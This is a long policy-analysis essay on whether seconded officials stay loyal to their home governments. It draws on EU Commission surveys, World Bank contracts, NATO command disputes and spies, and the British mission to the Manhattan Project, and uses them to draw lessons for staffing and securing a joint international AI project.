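Hooghe compared officials with different lengths of service instead of following the same officials over time. If those who disliked the EU's growing powers tended to leave early, her comparison would overstate how much long service increased support for those powers. More than half of the officials she interviewed for the first survey had left the Commission by September 2001.

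She also asked about independence from national influence. Officials needed no instructions to see that this influence affected their own careers, because governments had informally divided the top posts among nationalities. One Danish director lost his chance of promotion when a younger compatriot with better political connections took the post reserved for Denmark. In 1996, officials whose compatriots were well organised in Brussels were less inclined to object to national influence. Support for independence was about 0.8 points lower, again on a seven-point scale, for each step up a three-step scale of national organisation.

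That pattern had disappeared by 2002. The Commission had resigned in 1999 over allegations of fraud and nepotism, and the next Commission had rejected national quotas. The reform may have changed officials' incentives, but Hooghe had also changed the wording of these questions, so it is hard to know how much the reform contributed.

Her results suggest that a short contract gives an institution little time to change what people believe. Even at the rate for officials who joined young, three years would move someone by less than a quarter of a point. Yet Trondal (2007) found that the supranational outlook of Commission secondees partly reflected "re-socialization" after they arrived. The two findings are compatible if a new job changes how people see their role faster than it changes their convictions. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* makes a similar distinction between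 role playing and persuasion. A secondee might faithfully act as a European official for three years, then return to the role of a national official at home.

The surveys of secondees described here stop before they return home. A project description from the Research Council of Norway proposed what would have been the first comprehensive survey of secondees after their return, so there was little earlier evidence to draw on. This is a large gap for a joint AI project. Such a project might recruit many people under 30, which would help, but it would probably not have 13 years to gain their loyalty before they knew something worth taking home.

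### Who wins World Bank contracts

People may act differently from how they answer a questionnaire, so Heinzel (2021), in *Divided loyalties?*, studied decisions at the World Bank, which finances development projects. The borrowing government does most of the purchasing, but a Bank official, the task team leader, must make sure the government follows the Bank's rules. Heinzel collected more than 50,000 contracts from 1,729 projects, covering 2000 to 2017. He worked out the leaders' nationalities from CVs, personal websites and the Bank's blog, then compared contracts that the same leader had overseen in their own country and in others.

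Domestic companies won about 80% of the contracts. In most of Heinzel's calculations, their chance of winning was 19 to 21 percentage points higher when the team leader was working in their own country. The gap shrank to 6 points once he allowed for differences between countries in each year. The smaller number is the better guide because domestic companies can win more often in some countries for reasons unrelated to the leader's loyalties. If an Indian leader supervises projects in both India and Nepal, for example, domestic companies will probably win more often in India because India has more of them.

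Heinzel then tried to distinguish favouritism from local knowledge by looking at how the borrowing governments had awarded the contracts. A leader who wanted to help companies at home could let the government shut out foreign competitors by restricting the bidding. But in most of the calculations, restricted bidding was 7 or 8 percentage points less common under leaders working in their home countries, and with the strictest statistical controls there was no clear difference. Heinzel concludes that these leaders were using local knowledge to find good domestic suppliers, as the Bank wants them to.

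This is a reasonable reading, but Heinzel has not ruled out bias. A government can favour a company in an open tender by writing the specification to suit it, and a sympathetic team leader can let this pass. If knowledge explains the pattern, foreigners who have run many projects in a country should also oversee more contracts for its companies. Heinzel found that they did, but the effect was weaker and lost statistical significance under the strictest controls. He could identify the nationality of only 49% of the team leaders on his original list, and those without a public profile may have behaved differently.

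The case is a mild test of loyalty because the Bank encourages the use of domestic suppliers, since spending with them does more for the local economy. A leader who helps them therefore serves both her country and her employer. In a joint AI project, those loyalties might conflict. An engineer might know and trust a monitoring system from a company at home, while the other partners would be safer with one they could inspect more easily.

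Elsewhere, staff do seem to bring business to their home countries. Between 2013 and 2018, companies from donor countries had an advantage in winning contracts at 20 UN organisations whose own officials chose the suppliers, partly because the donors' nationals were on the staff. But a purchasing officer might favour companies from home either out of loyalty or because she has heard of them.

A mixed team might cancel out such preferences, since a French colleague has no reason to share a German's preference for German companies. Neither Hooghe nor Heinzel tested this. Heinzel recorded the nationality of only the team leader, so his results cannot show whether foreign colleagues restrained the leader.

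### Senior posts and shared beliefs

Governments evidently think nationality matters, because they compete hard for senior posts. The five permanent members of the Security Council make up less than 3% of the UN's member states but received more than 20% of senior nominations between 1995 and 2022, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). French nationals, for example, have long held the top peacekeeping job. This goes against a General Assembly rule that nationals of one state should not generally succeed each other in a senior post, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*.

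Counting states makes the five look more favoured than they are, because about a quarter of the world's people live in them. Relative to population, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland held the largest number of senior posts in the UN Secretariat from 1947 to 2007. But we can infer little about what officials do in their posts from how many posts their governments win. A Finnish under-secretary might do nothing for Finland, and a government might want the post mainly for prestige.

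Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, the number of professional staff from a country tended to rise when one of its nationals led the agency. The leader may have favoured compatriots, but funding could also explain the rise, because the leader's home government tended to give the agency more money, and donors often have a say over the posts they fund.

Nationality is a crude measure of what an official believes. Kharitonova and Bunina (2025), of a Russian state research institute, look at where senior UN officials studied as well as where they come from. Foreign study may matter less than expected, since Hooghe found that it had no clear effect on Commission officials' support for a stronger EU. Officials' political beliefs may matter more. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) examines how those beliefs affect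 policy, and Kentikelenis writes in an account for Bocconi University that individual officials' ideologies play a significant part.

Officials can share an outlook with people from another country as easily as with their compatriots. According to *Playing Favorites* (2014), the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, favoured borrowers whose economic policymakers held beliefs similar to its own officials'. A staff from dozens of countries can therefore still share a bias. If most of a joint AI project's researchers had trained at the same few American companies, they might share those companies' assumptions about which risks were acceptable, whatever their nationalities.

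### When one person matters more than the average

Trondal, Hooghe and Heinzel measured general tendencies, which are what matter when thousands of officials each make small decisions. A survey that found 99% of staff loyal would be excellent news for the Commission, but a secret project that let 100 such people copy its model weights would still be at risk. If each had a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was disloyal would be 63%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. A survey of 400 volunteers could easily miss a single disloyal person.

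Favouritism is also easier to catch in open bodies. Commission officials must clear their proposals with other departments, and Heinzel could study the World Bank because it publishes data on its contracts and projects. A secret project would have fewer people able to check each decision, and outsiders could not analyse its records for signs of bias.

Governments would probably behave differently too. The evidence for a revolving door may be weak partly because most ministries care little what their secondees do, and a government that thought its security depended on an AI model would care much more. The Commission's members are also close partners, so their secondees' behaviour tells us little about how Americans and Chinese would behave in the same laboratory.

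The evidence on shared outlook probably applies better to a joint AI project than the evidence on loyalty, because it does not depend on how much governments care. People from different countries may sincerely disagree about which political requests a model should refuse, or how much risk to accept before releasing it. The project could have staff from several countries review such decisions, and they would have a fair chance of noticing one another's national assumptions. Such reviews would do much less to stop someone from copying the model's weights.

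## Whether officers in NATO staffs obey the alliance or their capitals

An officer on a NATO staff remains a member of his own country's armed forces. His country pays him, decides his promotions and can order him home, but an alliance commander, often from another country, assigns his daily work. The alliance and his government usually agree, so the best evidence about which he obeys comes from the few occasions when they disagreed.

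### What governments keep when they lend troops

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine*, in its British edition, divides military authority into several grades. The highest, full command, covers every aspect of operations and administration and "exists only within national services". Governments lend NATO commanders one of two lesser powers. Operational command lets a commander assign missions, deploy units and move forces between subordinates. The narrower power, operational control, usually covers specific missions limited by function, time or place, and doesn't let the commander split up a unit. If Spain lent a battalion under operational control to guard a port, the commander could direct how it guarded the port but couldn't send its engineers to build a bridge elsewhere.

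According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2024), the allies traditionally grant the Supreme Allied Commander Europe operational command during an operation. But even he has no administrative control, which includes managing personnel, so he cannot promote a Danish colonel for serving the alliance well, or keep her if Denmark wants her back. She also remains subject to Danish military law, since a 1951 treaty lets each member exercise jurisdiction over its own forces in other members' territory.

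Governments also attach limits, known as caveats, to where and how their troops may fight. A senior national officer can go further and play a "red card", refusing a particular NATO order on his country's behalf. To use these powers well, a government needs to know what NATO's headquarters are planning. According to the British notes in the doctrine, the UK will keep "multiple touchpoints" inside them so that the Ministry of Defence retains national oversight. A British officer who keeps London informed is therefore acting in line with published doctrine, whereas a UN official who did the same would be breaking staff rules.

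Some commanders hold a national and a NATO post at once. The supreme commander has always been an American who also commands US forces in Europe, so he answers to the allies collectively in one job and to the president in the other. The allies get a commander who can speak directly to Washington, but they have little say over his national career. General Christopher Donahue had led both NATO's land command and the US Army in Europe and Africa. When he gave up the US Army post in July 2026, the Army did not explain why (Sampson, 2026, *Gen. Christopher Donahue relinquishes command of US Army Europe and Africa*).

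### Two generals at Pristina

In June 1999 NATO had just finished bombing Yugoslavia, and its peacekeepers were about to enter Kosovo. Russia, which had opposed the bombing, sent some of its peacekeepers in Bosnia to the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital. General Wesley Clark, the American supreme commander, wanted to stop the Russians from controlling the airfield, but Lieutenant-General Sir Michael Jackson, the British commander of NATO's peacekeeping force, would not help.

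Accounts differ on what Clark wanted. The Independent reported that he ordered an air assault to seize the airfield before the Russians arrived, while Prishtina Insight describes an order to evict them. In both accounts, Jackson told Clark that he wasn't going to start a third world war for him. The Spectator (1999) adds that Jackson "did not exactly refuse the order", but made clear that national commanders were using their red cards, first the French, then the Americans and finally the British.

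In the hours after the order, both generals sought political backing from their own capitals, and only Jackson got it, according to the Newsweek report on which The Independent relied. Clark had also asked Admiral James Ellis, the American head of NATO's southern command and Jackson's immediate superior, for helicopters. Ellis referred the request to Washington, where General Hugh Shelton, the most senior American officer, conferred with his British counterpart, General Sir Charles Guthrie, and they decided not to endorse Clark's plan.

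Jackson's refusal gave the capitals time to intervene, and it is good evidence that an officer in an integrated command can resist an order he thinks reckless. It is much weaker evidence that a foreign officer can stop the United States from doing what it wants, because Washington did not want the operation. If Shelton had backed Clark, Jackson could still have withheld British troops, but Ellis would have had no reason to withhold American helicopters, and Clark might have tried the operation with American soldiers.

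The military chiefs of two of the nineteen countries then in NATO settled the dispute. An officer from a small ally with the same doubts as Jackson might have found that his capital's support carried much less weight.

Neither general's career depended on NATO afterwards. Jackson later headed the British Army. That July the Pentagon announced that Clark would leave Europe a few months early, though Pristina alone probably does not explain this.

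### German crews and the war in Libya

NATO's AWACS fleet, based at Geilenkirchen in Germany, has multinational crews who use radar to watch the sky and direct other planes. The fleet is a better test of mixed manning than the destroyer Ricketts because the alliance owns the aircraft and a government did withdraw its people.

In March 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised a no-fly zone over Libya. It then withdrew 60 to 70 Germans from AWACS missions over the Mediterranean, along with four ships and their 550 personnel, according to SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011). German law made it hard for the government to leave the crews in place without parliament's approval. In 2008 the Constitutional Court had ruled that the government should have sought that approval before letting Germans fly in AWACS aircraft over Turkey during the 2003 Iraq crisis.

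Berlin tried to make up for the withdrawal elsewhere. Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011) reported that parliament voted 407 to 113 on 25 March to send 300 people for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which would free other NATO crews for Libya. The defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, said in DW's *German AWACS answer* (2011) that he wanted to relieve the strain on NATO. A German press account in German History in Documents and Images (2011) found the policy inconsistent, since Germany was indirectly helping with a war it had declined to join.

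The fleet kept flying after the withdrawal. Between the end of March and the end of October, NATO's own AWACS aircraft flew nearly 250 missions totalling more than 2,100 hours, according to NATO E-3A Component's *Component receives pennant for Operation Unified Protector* (2014). By our arithmetic, that is a little more than one mission a day, averaging about eight and a half hours. The commander of the detachment in Sicily told Northern Skies Aviation that it had two complete crews and a reserve, and worked beside about 80 British staff with two AWACS aircraft of their own. These aircraft directed all of NATO's air operations over Libya, which totalled more than 26,500 flights, according to NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011).

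NATO might have flown more with the Germans on board, and it coped partly because Germany helped to replace them. Even so, mixed crews let Germany stay out of the war without giving it the power to stop it. The planners of the Multilateral Force had hoped that mixed crews would keep any government from taking a ship home. Germany did not take an aircraft home, but it withdrew its people, and spare crews made their absence tolerable. Spare staff could similarly keep a joint AI project running through a minor quarrel, but like the interchangeable sailors on the Ricketts, they would also make a takeover easier.

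### Turkish officers after the coup attempt

On 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's military tried and failed to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. *Turkey's purged officers stuck in limbo* (Schultz, 2017) describes a Turkish officer who was hosting a barbecue that evening at NATO's military headquarters in Mons, Belgium. Within a year, he and many other officers had lost their careers in the purge that followed.

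*Turkey Purges NATO Military Envoys after Failed Coup* (Emmott, 2016) describes a classified dispatch of 27 September that ordered 149 military envoys to return to Turkey. They worked at NATO posts in Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain, and included some of the best-trained people in the Turkish forces. In December the supreme commander, General Curtis Scaparrotti, said publicly that about 150 Turkish officers had gone. DW's *NATO* (2016) reported that this was around half of the Turkish officers in the command, and that Turkey had by then refilled about half of the empty posts. According to Military Times (2016), Scaparrotti described the officers he had lost as talented and capable, and called their departure "a degradation on my staff".

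Scaparrotti could do little to protect the Turkish officers, because they had never belonged to NATO. He raised their welfare with General Hulusi Akar, the head of Turkey's armed forces, and said that Akar's assurances had allayed his concerns. The officers were less reassured. Turkey had jailed some of those who went home, and most of the rest were in hiding, according to DW. *Turkey's NATO officials seek asylum in Germany* (Akal, 2016) reports that most of the personnel whom Turkey recalled from NATO bases in Germany refused to go. Another officer asked for asylum in the United States while on a NATO assignment there, according to the Atlantic Council.

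NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, confirmed in November that some officers had requested asylum and said each ally would decide on the requests as a national matter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Some Turkish military officers at NATO seeking asylum*. An officer granted asylum could avoid prison but not keep his post, which belonged to Turkey. Vladimir Yakimetz, the Soviet translator who broke with Moscow, had worked for an organisation whose head could legally have offered him a job, but NATO's commanders could not do the same for officers on loan.

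A count of the staff by nationality would have shown the number of Turks dip after the purge and recover as replacements arrived, but not that Ankara had removed people it distrusted and chosen their successors in the middle of a crackdown. A joint AI project that relied on seconded inspectors would have the same weakness, since a government could replace an awkward inspector shortly before it broke the rules. Fixed terms that the home government cannot cut short would help.

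### Three spies

Many officers report to their own governments on what happens inside NATO as part of their job. The people who betrayed the alliance most notoriously were working for someone other than their own governments.

Rainer Rupp, a West German, had a post in NATO's economics department by 1977 and began passing secrets to East Germany two years later, according to The Independent. By his own account in The Berliner, he used microphotography in his office to shrink documents to tiny dots and gave them to a courier from East Berlin. The documents included papers marked "COSMIC TOP SECRET", NATO's highest classification, according to the German Spy Museum's *The life of a master spy*. Newspapers reported that his spy ring passed on more than 10,000 pages. Prosecutors would not confirm the figure, but said the information was reliable and always up to date, and had put West German security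 at a severe disadvantage.

Rupp worked among colleagues from many countries for more than a decade, and none of them exposed him. He says people knew about his left-wing past and put it down to youthful enthusiasm. The German authorities learned only in 1990, from the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, that a spy code-named Topaz had existed. Stasi officers had hidden or destroyed the files that could identify him. In 1993 Germany obtained some of the hidden files and traced him, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Police arrested him and his British wife while they were visiting Germany from Brussels (Los Angeles Times, *Germany Arrests Top NATO Official, British Wife in Spy Case*). If East Germany had survived, he might well have kept his secret until he retired.

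Pierre-Henri Bunel was a French army officer who worked in Brussels for France's own military mission to NATO. In 1998, during a crisis over Kosovo, he gave a Serbian agent, Jovan Milanovic, details of the air strikes NATO was planning against Yugoslavia. The Los Angeles Times article *Officer Held for Alleged Aid to Serbs* cited sources close to the investigation who said he had admitted this and said he did it out of sympathy for the Serbs. It is unclear how investigators identified him, but they arrested him soon after the crisis. A French military court convicted him of treason in 2001, and he left prison in 2002. Serbia's president later gave him a medal for a "heroic act", according to Expatica's *Ex-French officer who gave Serbs target info given medal*.

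Herman Simm, who began spying for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in 1995, was an Estonian official, not a NATO employee. Until 2006 he headed Estonia's National Security Authority, the office responsible for protecting NATO secrets there. According to the Warsaw Institute, every document that NATO and its members sent to Estonia passed through his hands from 2004, when the country joined the alliance, until he lost that post. He then kept copying papers as a ministry adviser.

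The published totals for the documents Simm passed on count different things. The Estonian prosecutor spoke of at least a few hundred classified Estonian and NATO documents, according to RFE/RL (2009). The Baltic Times' *Toots warns of increasing espionage* reported that the country's security police counted at least 3,294 internal Estonian documents, including 386 EU ones. Some of the NATO documents dealt with the installation and use of the alliance's encryption systems, which may matter more than how many documents he passed on. According to RFE/RL (2019), Der Spiegel cited a classified 141-page NATO report in calling him the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history.

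Simm used each dead drop, a hiding place where he left material for his contact, only once, and he met his Russian handler in ten countries, according to Eesti.ca. It also reports that six foreign governments had vetted him and found nothing. An intelligence officer led Western services to him. The Estonian security police then collected evidence with allied help and arrested him on 21 September 2008. A court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison, according to the Associated Press (2019).

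None of the three men was serving his own government, so they are poor examples of the usual worry that secondees will favour the state that lent them. Simm's case also suggests that a joint body can lose its secrets even if everyone it hires is loyal. Keeping Estonians out of NATO's headquarters would not have stopped him, because he saw what the headquarters sent to Estonia. If a joint AI project sent its security plans to every partner's capital, its weakest point might likewise be a ministry official outside the project's staff.

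### The United States and its allies in 2026

In January 2026 a dispute over Greenland, an autonomous part of Denmark, created a possible conflict of loyalty for General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's supreme commander. President Trump was demanding control of the island and had not ruled out force. Denmark's military intelligence service had flagged the United States as a national security concern, according to the Atlantic Council's *Trump’s quest for Greenland could be NATO’s darkest hour* (2026). Grynkewich answered to Trump, but his NATO post required him to defend the territory Trump was threatening.

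On 9 January, Grynkewich told reporters in Finland that the dispute over Greenland had not affected his work and that NATO was ready to defend every inch of its territory, according to AFP's *NATO 'far from being in a crisis' over Greenland* (2026). He would not comment on whether the alliance could survive without the United States. Later that month, after a meeting of the allies' military chiefs, he said that no "military dimension" of the political discussions had reached them. Mint's *At Nato's HQ, military chiefs tune out battle over Greenland* describes a headquarters determined to "keep calm and carry on".

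General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired British commander, by contrast described "chaos and bewilderment" inside NATO headquarters in *Uncharted territory for Nato amid deepening transatlantic uncertainty* (Harding, 2026). Barrons no longer served there, but the officers who sounded calm had strong reasons to do so, and it's hard to know which account was closer to the truth.

Trump never gave an order to take Greenland, so nobody knows what Grynkewich would have done with one. He might not have received it, because in 2025 the Pentagon had moved Greenland from the area of his American command to that of Northern Command, which is not part of NATO. If the order had gone there, the European officers on his NATO staff could not have blocked it and might have learned of it from the news. A mixed staff can only watch and refuse what passes through its own headquarters, and a member can always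 bypass it by using its own forces, over which it keeps full command.

The United States was also reducing its part in the staffs. It planned to cut about 200 posts from NATO bodies that had about 400 Americans between them, mostly by not replacing people as they left, according to NDTV's *US To Cut Roughly 200 NATO Positions Amid Trump's Greenland Threats*. The bodies included an intelligence centre in Britain and the special operations command in Brussels. A NATO official said such changes were not unusual, but a British officer told Harding that he had visited one headquarters division in December and found only a token American presence.

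The larger decisions of 2026 did not depend on the staffs. In June the United States told its allies that in a crisis it would no longer supply an aircraft carrier, refuelling planes and dozens of fighters, among other forces. Grynkewich began drawing up backup plans to defend Europe without them, according to ABC News' *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup plans* (2026). He was doing his NATO job conscientiously, but he could not order the United States, his other employer, to send a carrier. In August Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO and plainly a critic of the policy, wrote in *This is How NATO Dies* (2026) about a Pentagon questionnaire that asked each ally whether it had been "publicly supportive" of Trump's foreign policy. He said it implied that the answers would help determine which American forces stayed in Europe.

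Day-to-day cooperation continued even so. B.T.'s *Forsvarschef* (2026) reports that when the allied military chiefs met in Copenhagen in September, their Danish host, General Michael Hyldgaard, stressed that work with the United States inside NATO was going on as before. Officers who know each other well can evidently keep an alliance running through a serious quarrel between their governments.

Mixed staffs have let the smaller allies refuse orders and have kept them informed about what NATO is planning, but have not given them as much influence as the United States. The allies are now trying to move some influence to Europe by changing who holds the senior posts. According to NATO (2026), General Nick Perry became the first British officer to lead its joint force command at Norfolk, Virginia, on 24 September, after a decision to strengthen European leadership. CSDS (2026), a research centre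 in Brussels, had proposed transferring such commands gradually, and only as European forces grew stronger.

That condition seems right. Perry's post gives him authority over the forces that governments choose to lend him, and Europe still has few substitutes for some of the equipment the United States is holding back. A joint AI project with a Korean director and a French head of security would be in much the same position if the United States owned most of its processors and could withdraw them.

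## Whether partners can trust each other's vetting: the British mission to the Manhattan Project

Six foreign governments vetted the Estonian spy Herman Simm and found nothing. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, did not vet its British scientists. It accepted the British government's assurances about them, including Klaus Fuchs, who was already spying for the Soviet Union.

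Britain in turn relied on American promises to share the results. British scientists worked in several parts of the project, including the laboratory that designed the bombs, but the United States stopped sharing results with Britain within a year of Japan's surrender.

### What the two governments agreed at Quebec

Britain might have joined on better terms if it had moved sooner. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, predicted that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and by July 1941 a British committee agreed. Fakley recounts in *The British Mission* that British officials still had reservations about merging their work with the Americans'. By the time they proposed closer cooperation in August 1942, the US Army had taken over the American project under General Leslie Groves, and the Americans probably no longer thought Britain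 had much to offer. By late 1943 the Americans expected to spend more than a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year.

Winston Churchill and President Roosevelt restored cooperation in August 1943 by signing the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. Churchill left it to the American president to decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war. Canada did not sign, but Churchill sent its prime minister a copy the same day and told him Canada would have a seat on the joint committee, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

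That committee, the Combined Policy Committee, had three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian. It was to settle any dispute over what the agreement meant, under the governments' control. The agreement included no voting rule, outside arbitrator or penalty for breaking a promise.

The agreement also limited what Britain could learn. Scientists working on the same part of the research were to exchange information fully. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants only where they helped to finish the bomb as soon as possible. A British physicist could therefore expect to learn what his job required, but Britain had no general right to know how to build the plants. The agreement did not cover security clearance, so the agencies running the project worked that out for themselves.

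### The mission and the compartments

Nineteen members of the British mission worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. About 35 more worked at Berkeley, California, on separating uranium with magnets. Others helped in New York with gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, but Britain withdrew them by the autumn of 1944.

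Despite its name, the British mission included refugees from several other countries. *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023) lists among them Frisch from Austria, Peierls and Fuchs from Germany, Joseph Rotblat from Poland and Boris Davison from Russia. Six of the mission's members led joint groups at Los Alamos. James Tuck suggested shaping the explosives around the plutonium into "lenses" so that the blast would compress it evenly. William Penney calculated the height at which the bombs should explode over Japan.

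Groves acknowledged that the British had contributed substantially, but said the United States could have managed without them. However, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, says that qualified American scientists almost unanimously believed the project would have taken significantly longer without its British and Canadian members.

Groves divided the project into compartments. About 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian efforts, and many did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Only a few hundred knew enough to give another country wide-ranging information. At Los Alamos, Groves's system kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. No British team worked at Hanford, the plant in Washington State that produced plutonium.

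These barriers limited the jobs British scientists could do more than the documents they could read. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later wrote that the British mission had complete access to all information and reports, even in areas where it played no direct part. If so, a British scientist could read about plutonium metallurgy without practising it. Lack of practical experience would slow a government trying to build its own bomb, but it offered little protection against a spy. Fuchs was also one of three people from Britain with access to every part of the gaseous diffusion work at Columbia University in New York.

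### How Fuchs passed

Fuchs joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany, fled from the Nazis in 1933 and took doctorates in Bristol and Edinburgh. Britain interned him as an enemy alien in 1940 and later released him. Peierls then wanted him for the bomb project in Birmingham. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls recalling some difficulty over security clearance. Officials told Peierls he could not explain the work to Fuchs, and he replied that Fuchs would be no use unless he knew exactly what it was for.

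The security service, MI5, had concerns about Fuchs but cleared him, with Peierls vouching for him, according to Kassimeris and Price (2023) in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*. By 1941 the British government knew that reports by the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had named Fuchs as a Communist. The claim was correct, but the government had no way to check it in wartime, and the Gestapo was not a trustworthy source about its own victims.

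Fuchs contacted the Soviets once he learned what the work was for. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* puts his offer to them in 1942, while a Soviet document quoted by Spartacus Educational describes him as a source from August 1941. Either way, he was already spying when he sailed for America in late 1943.

The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, received written assurances from Britain that Fuchs was loyal and trustworthy. It did not ask what evidence or procedure they were based on, because the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation. Britain had knowingly lowered its vetting standards for the war. Kassimeris and Price write that it cleared a significant number of scientists with Communist beliefs whom it would have refused in peacetime. The Americans were therefore relying on British assurances without knowing what would have disqualified a scientist.

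An American investigation probably would not have caught Fuchs, since he had spent most of his life in Germany and investigators could not go there. The Manhattan District was also in a hurry. The Soviet Union was an ally, and much of the District's security effort went into keeping out agents of Germany, Italy and Japan. But Groves might well have refused to take Fuchs if Britain had sent the Gestapo allegation along with the clearance. A joint AI project could ask each partner to share its unresolved doubts about a person as well as its verdict. Governments would resist sharing doubts that came from secret sources, but even a warning that a doubt existed would help the other partners decide how much access to allow.

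Once inside the project, Fuchs gave his colleagues no reason to suspect him. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy notes that he was known for scrupulously obeying security rules. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, said, "If he was a spy, he played his role absolutely perfectly," and called him one of the most valuable men in the division.

A better balance of nationalities would not have helped, because Fuchs was passing his work to the Soviet Union, not to either partner. He was doing excellent work for both countries, so an American watching for British attempts to gain a commercial advantage would have found nothing odd in his behaviour, and neither would a Briton on guard against the Americans.

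The two governments kept trusting the same procedure after the war. In November 1947 Fuchs returned to the United States as a British delegate to a conference on which wartime secrets the United States, Britain and Canada could declassify. American officials had cleared him about two weeks after Britain asked. By then Britain had jailed another member of the joint effort, Allan Nunn May, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

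Prompted by the security officer at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory where Fuchs now headed theoretical physics, MI5 had even watched Fuchs for several months that year. It found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Time's *Worse Than Murder* reports that his name had also been in a notebook among the papers from a Canadian spy case, but that nobody made the connection for a long time.

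American codebreakers eventually exposed Fuchs. They had recovered Soviet messages from 1944 that mentioned a source called REST, and AFSA (1950), a memo from the American codebreaking agency, dates his identification to August 1949. Investigators knew that the source had belonged to the British contingent, which left MI5 with two main suspects, Fuchs and Peierls. Fuchs confessed in early 1950. One partner's intelligence service had found what the other's had missed, which is an advantage of having several services involved. But Fuchs's American colleagues had noticed nothing, and finding him took more than five years and required intercepted messages.

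### How much time he saved the Soviet Union

Fuchs gave Moscow written, quantitative data on gaseous diffusion and on the weapons work at Los Alamos, along with information from Harwell. He also knew the early thinking about a hydrogen bomb. The diffusion data may have been especially useful because the Americans had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before finding that diffusion was by far the best. A country that knew this could skip the other two processes.

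Estimates of the time this saved vary widely, partly because they cover different things. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought Fuchs alone might have advanced the Soviet project by a year. William Laurence, a New York Times science writer who had visited Los Alamos during the war, said at least three years and perhaps ten. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy credited Fuchs and three other people together with at least 18 months. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, estimated that all Soviet atomic intelligence saved about a year. They work at the institute that grew out of the first Soviet bomb laboratory, so they have some reason to credit its scientists rather than the spies. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, two or three years later than it did.

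Laurence's figure looks much too high. At a 1996 conference described in Reed and Kramish's *Trinity at Dubna*, the Soviet spymaster Vladimir Barkovsky said that espionage had saved time but had not played the most important role, and that it was almost impossible to steal the practical details of reprocessing fuel, working the metal and making the weapon. A spymaster might be expected to claim more, but he was speaking to Soviet bomb designers, which may have made him more modest.

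Other evidence from the conference supports him. A chemical process for purifying plutonium was supposed to make it a million times purer, but at first made it only 860 times purer, and chemists had to redevelop the whole system. The Soviets took 32 months from their first chain reaction to their first bomb, one month longer than the Americans. The Soviet plants had made enough plutonium for one bomb by the end of June 1949, and the test followed on 29 August, which suggests that the date depended more on the plutonium supply than on the design. The Soviets also found about 45 tonnes of uranium in eastern Germany, which alone saved them perhaps a year, about as much as many people credit to Fuchs.

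A thief who took the weights of a finished AI model would probably save a rival more time than Fuchs did. A researcher who memorised the project's training methods would be a closer equivalent to Fuchs. A government would still need chips, data and engineers to use those methods, much as Stalin needed uranium and chemists.

### The Americans who spied

Senator John Bricker said Fuchs's arrest made him even more certain that he had been right to oppose using foreign scientists on atomic projects. The cases of the other spies only partly support his view.

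David Greenglass was born in New York and had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen. The US Army nevertheless sent him to Los Alamos, where he made moulds for the explosive lenses and gave a Soviet courier sketches of them. He later passed on a diagram of the bomb. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered him the least useful of its four cases, because he lacked the training to answer the Soviets' questions about the mathematics.

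Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, did more damage. In 1944, when he was nineteen, he offered the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. The FBI learned of him from the same set of decoded messages that exposed Fuchs, but the government never prosecuted him. George Koval, born in Iowa, had trained with Soviet military intelligence before the US Army drafted him and assigned him to the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

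American vetting had missed all three, so it was not obviously better than Britain's. The British record was still bad. Nunn May, a British-born Communist who worked in Canada and visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times, gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist on the Anglo-Canadian team, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, although nobody has proved that he spied beforehand. The British had one spy among their nineteen people at Los Alamos, a much higher rate than the Americans had there, but one case is too few to infer much from.

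Bricker's policy would have excluded Fuchs and Pontecorvo, but also Bethe, who was German-born, and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor. Greenglass, Hall and Koval would have stayed. The known spies shared a sympathy for communism, which an investigator could sometimes have discovered from a person's past. But most sympathisers never spied, and excluding them all would have deprived the project of many able people.

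Secrets also leaked from outside the laboratories. The historian John Earl Haynes writes on the Nuclear Museum's website that Moscow probably first learned of atomic bomb projects from England. A major source was John Cairncross, private secretary to the minister who chaired the committee supervising the British programme.

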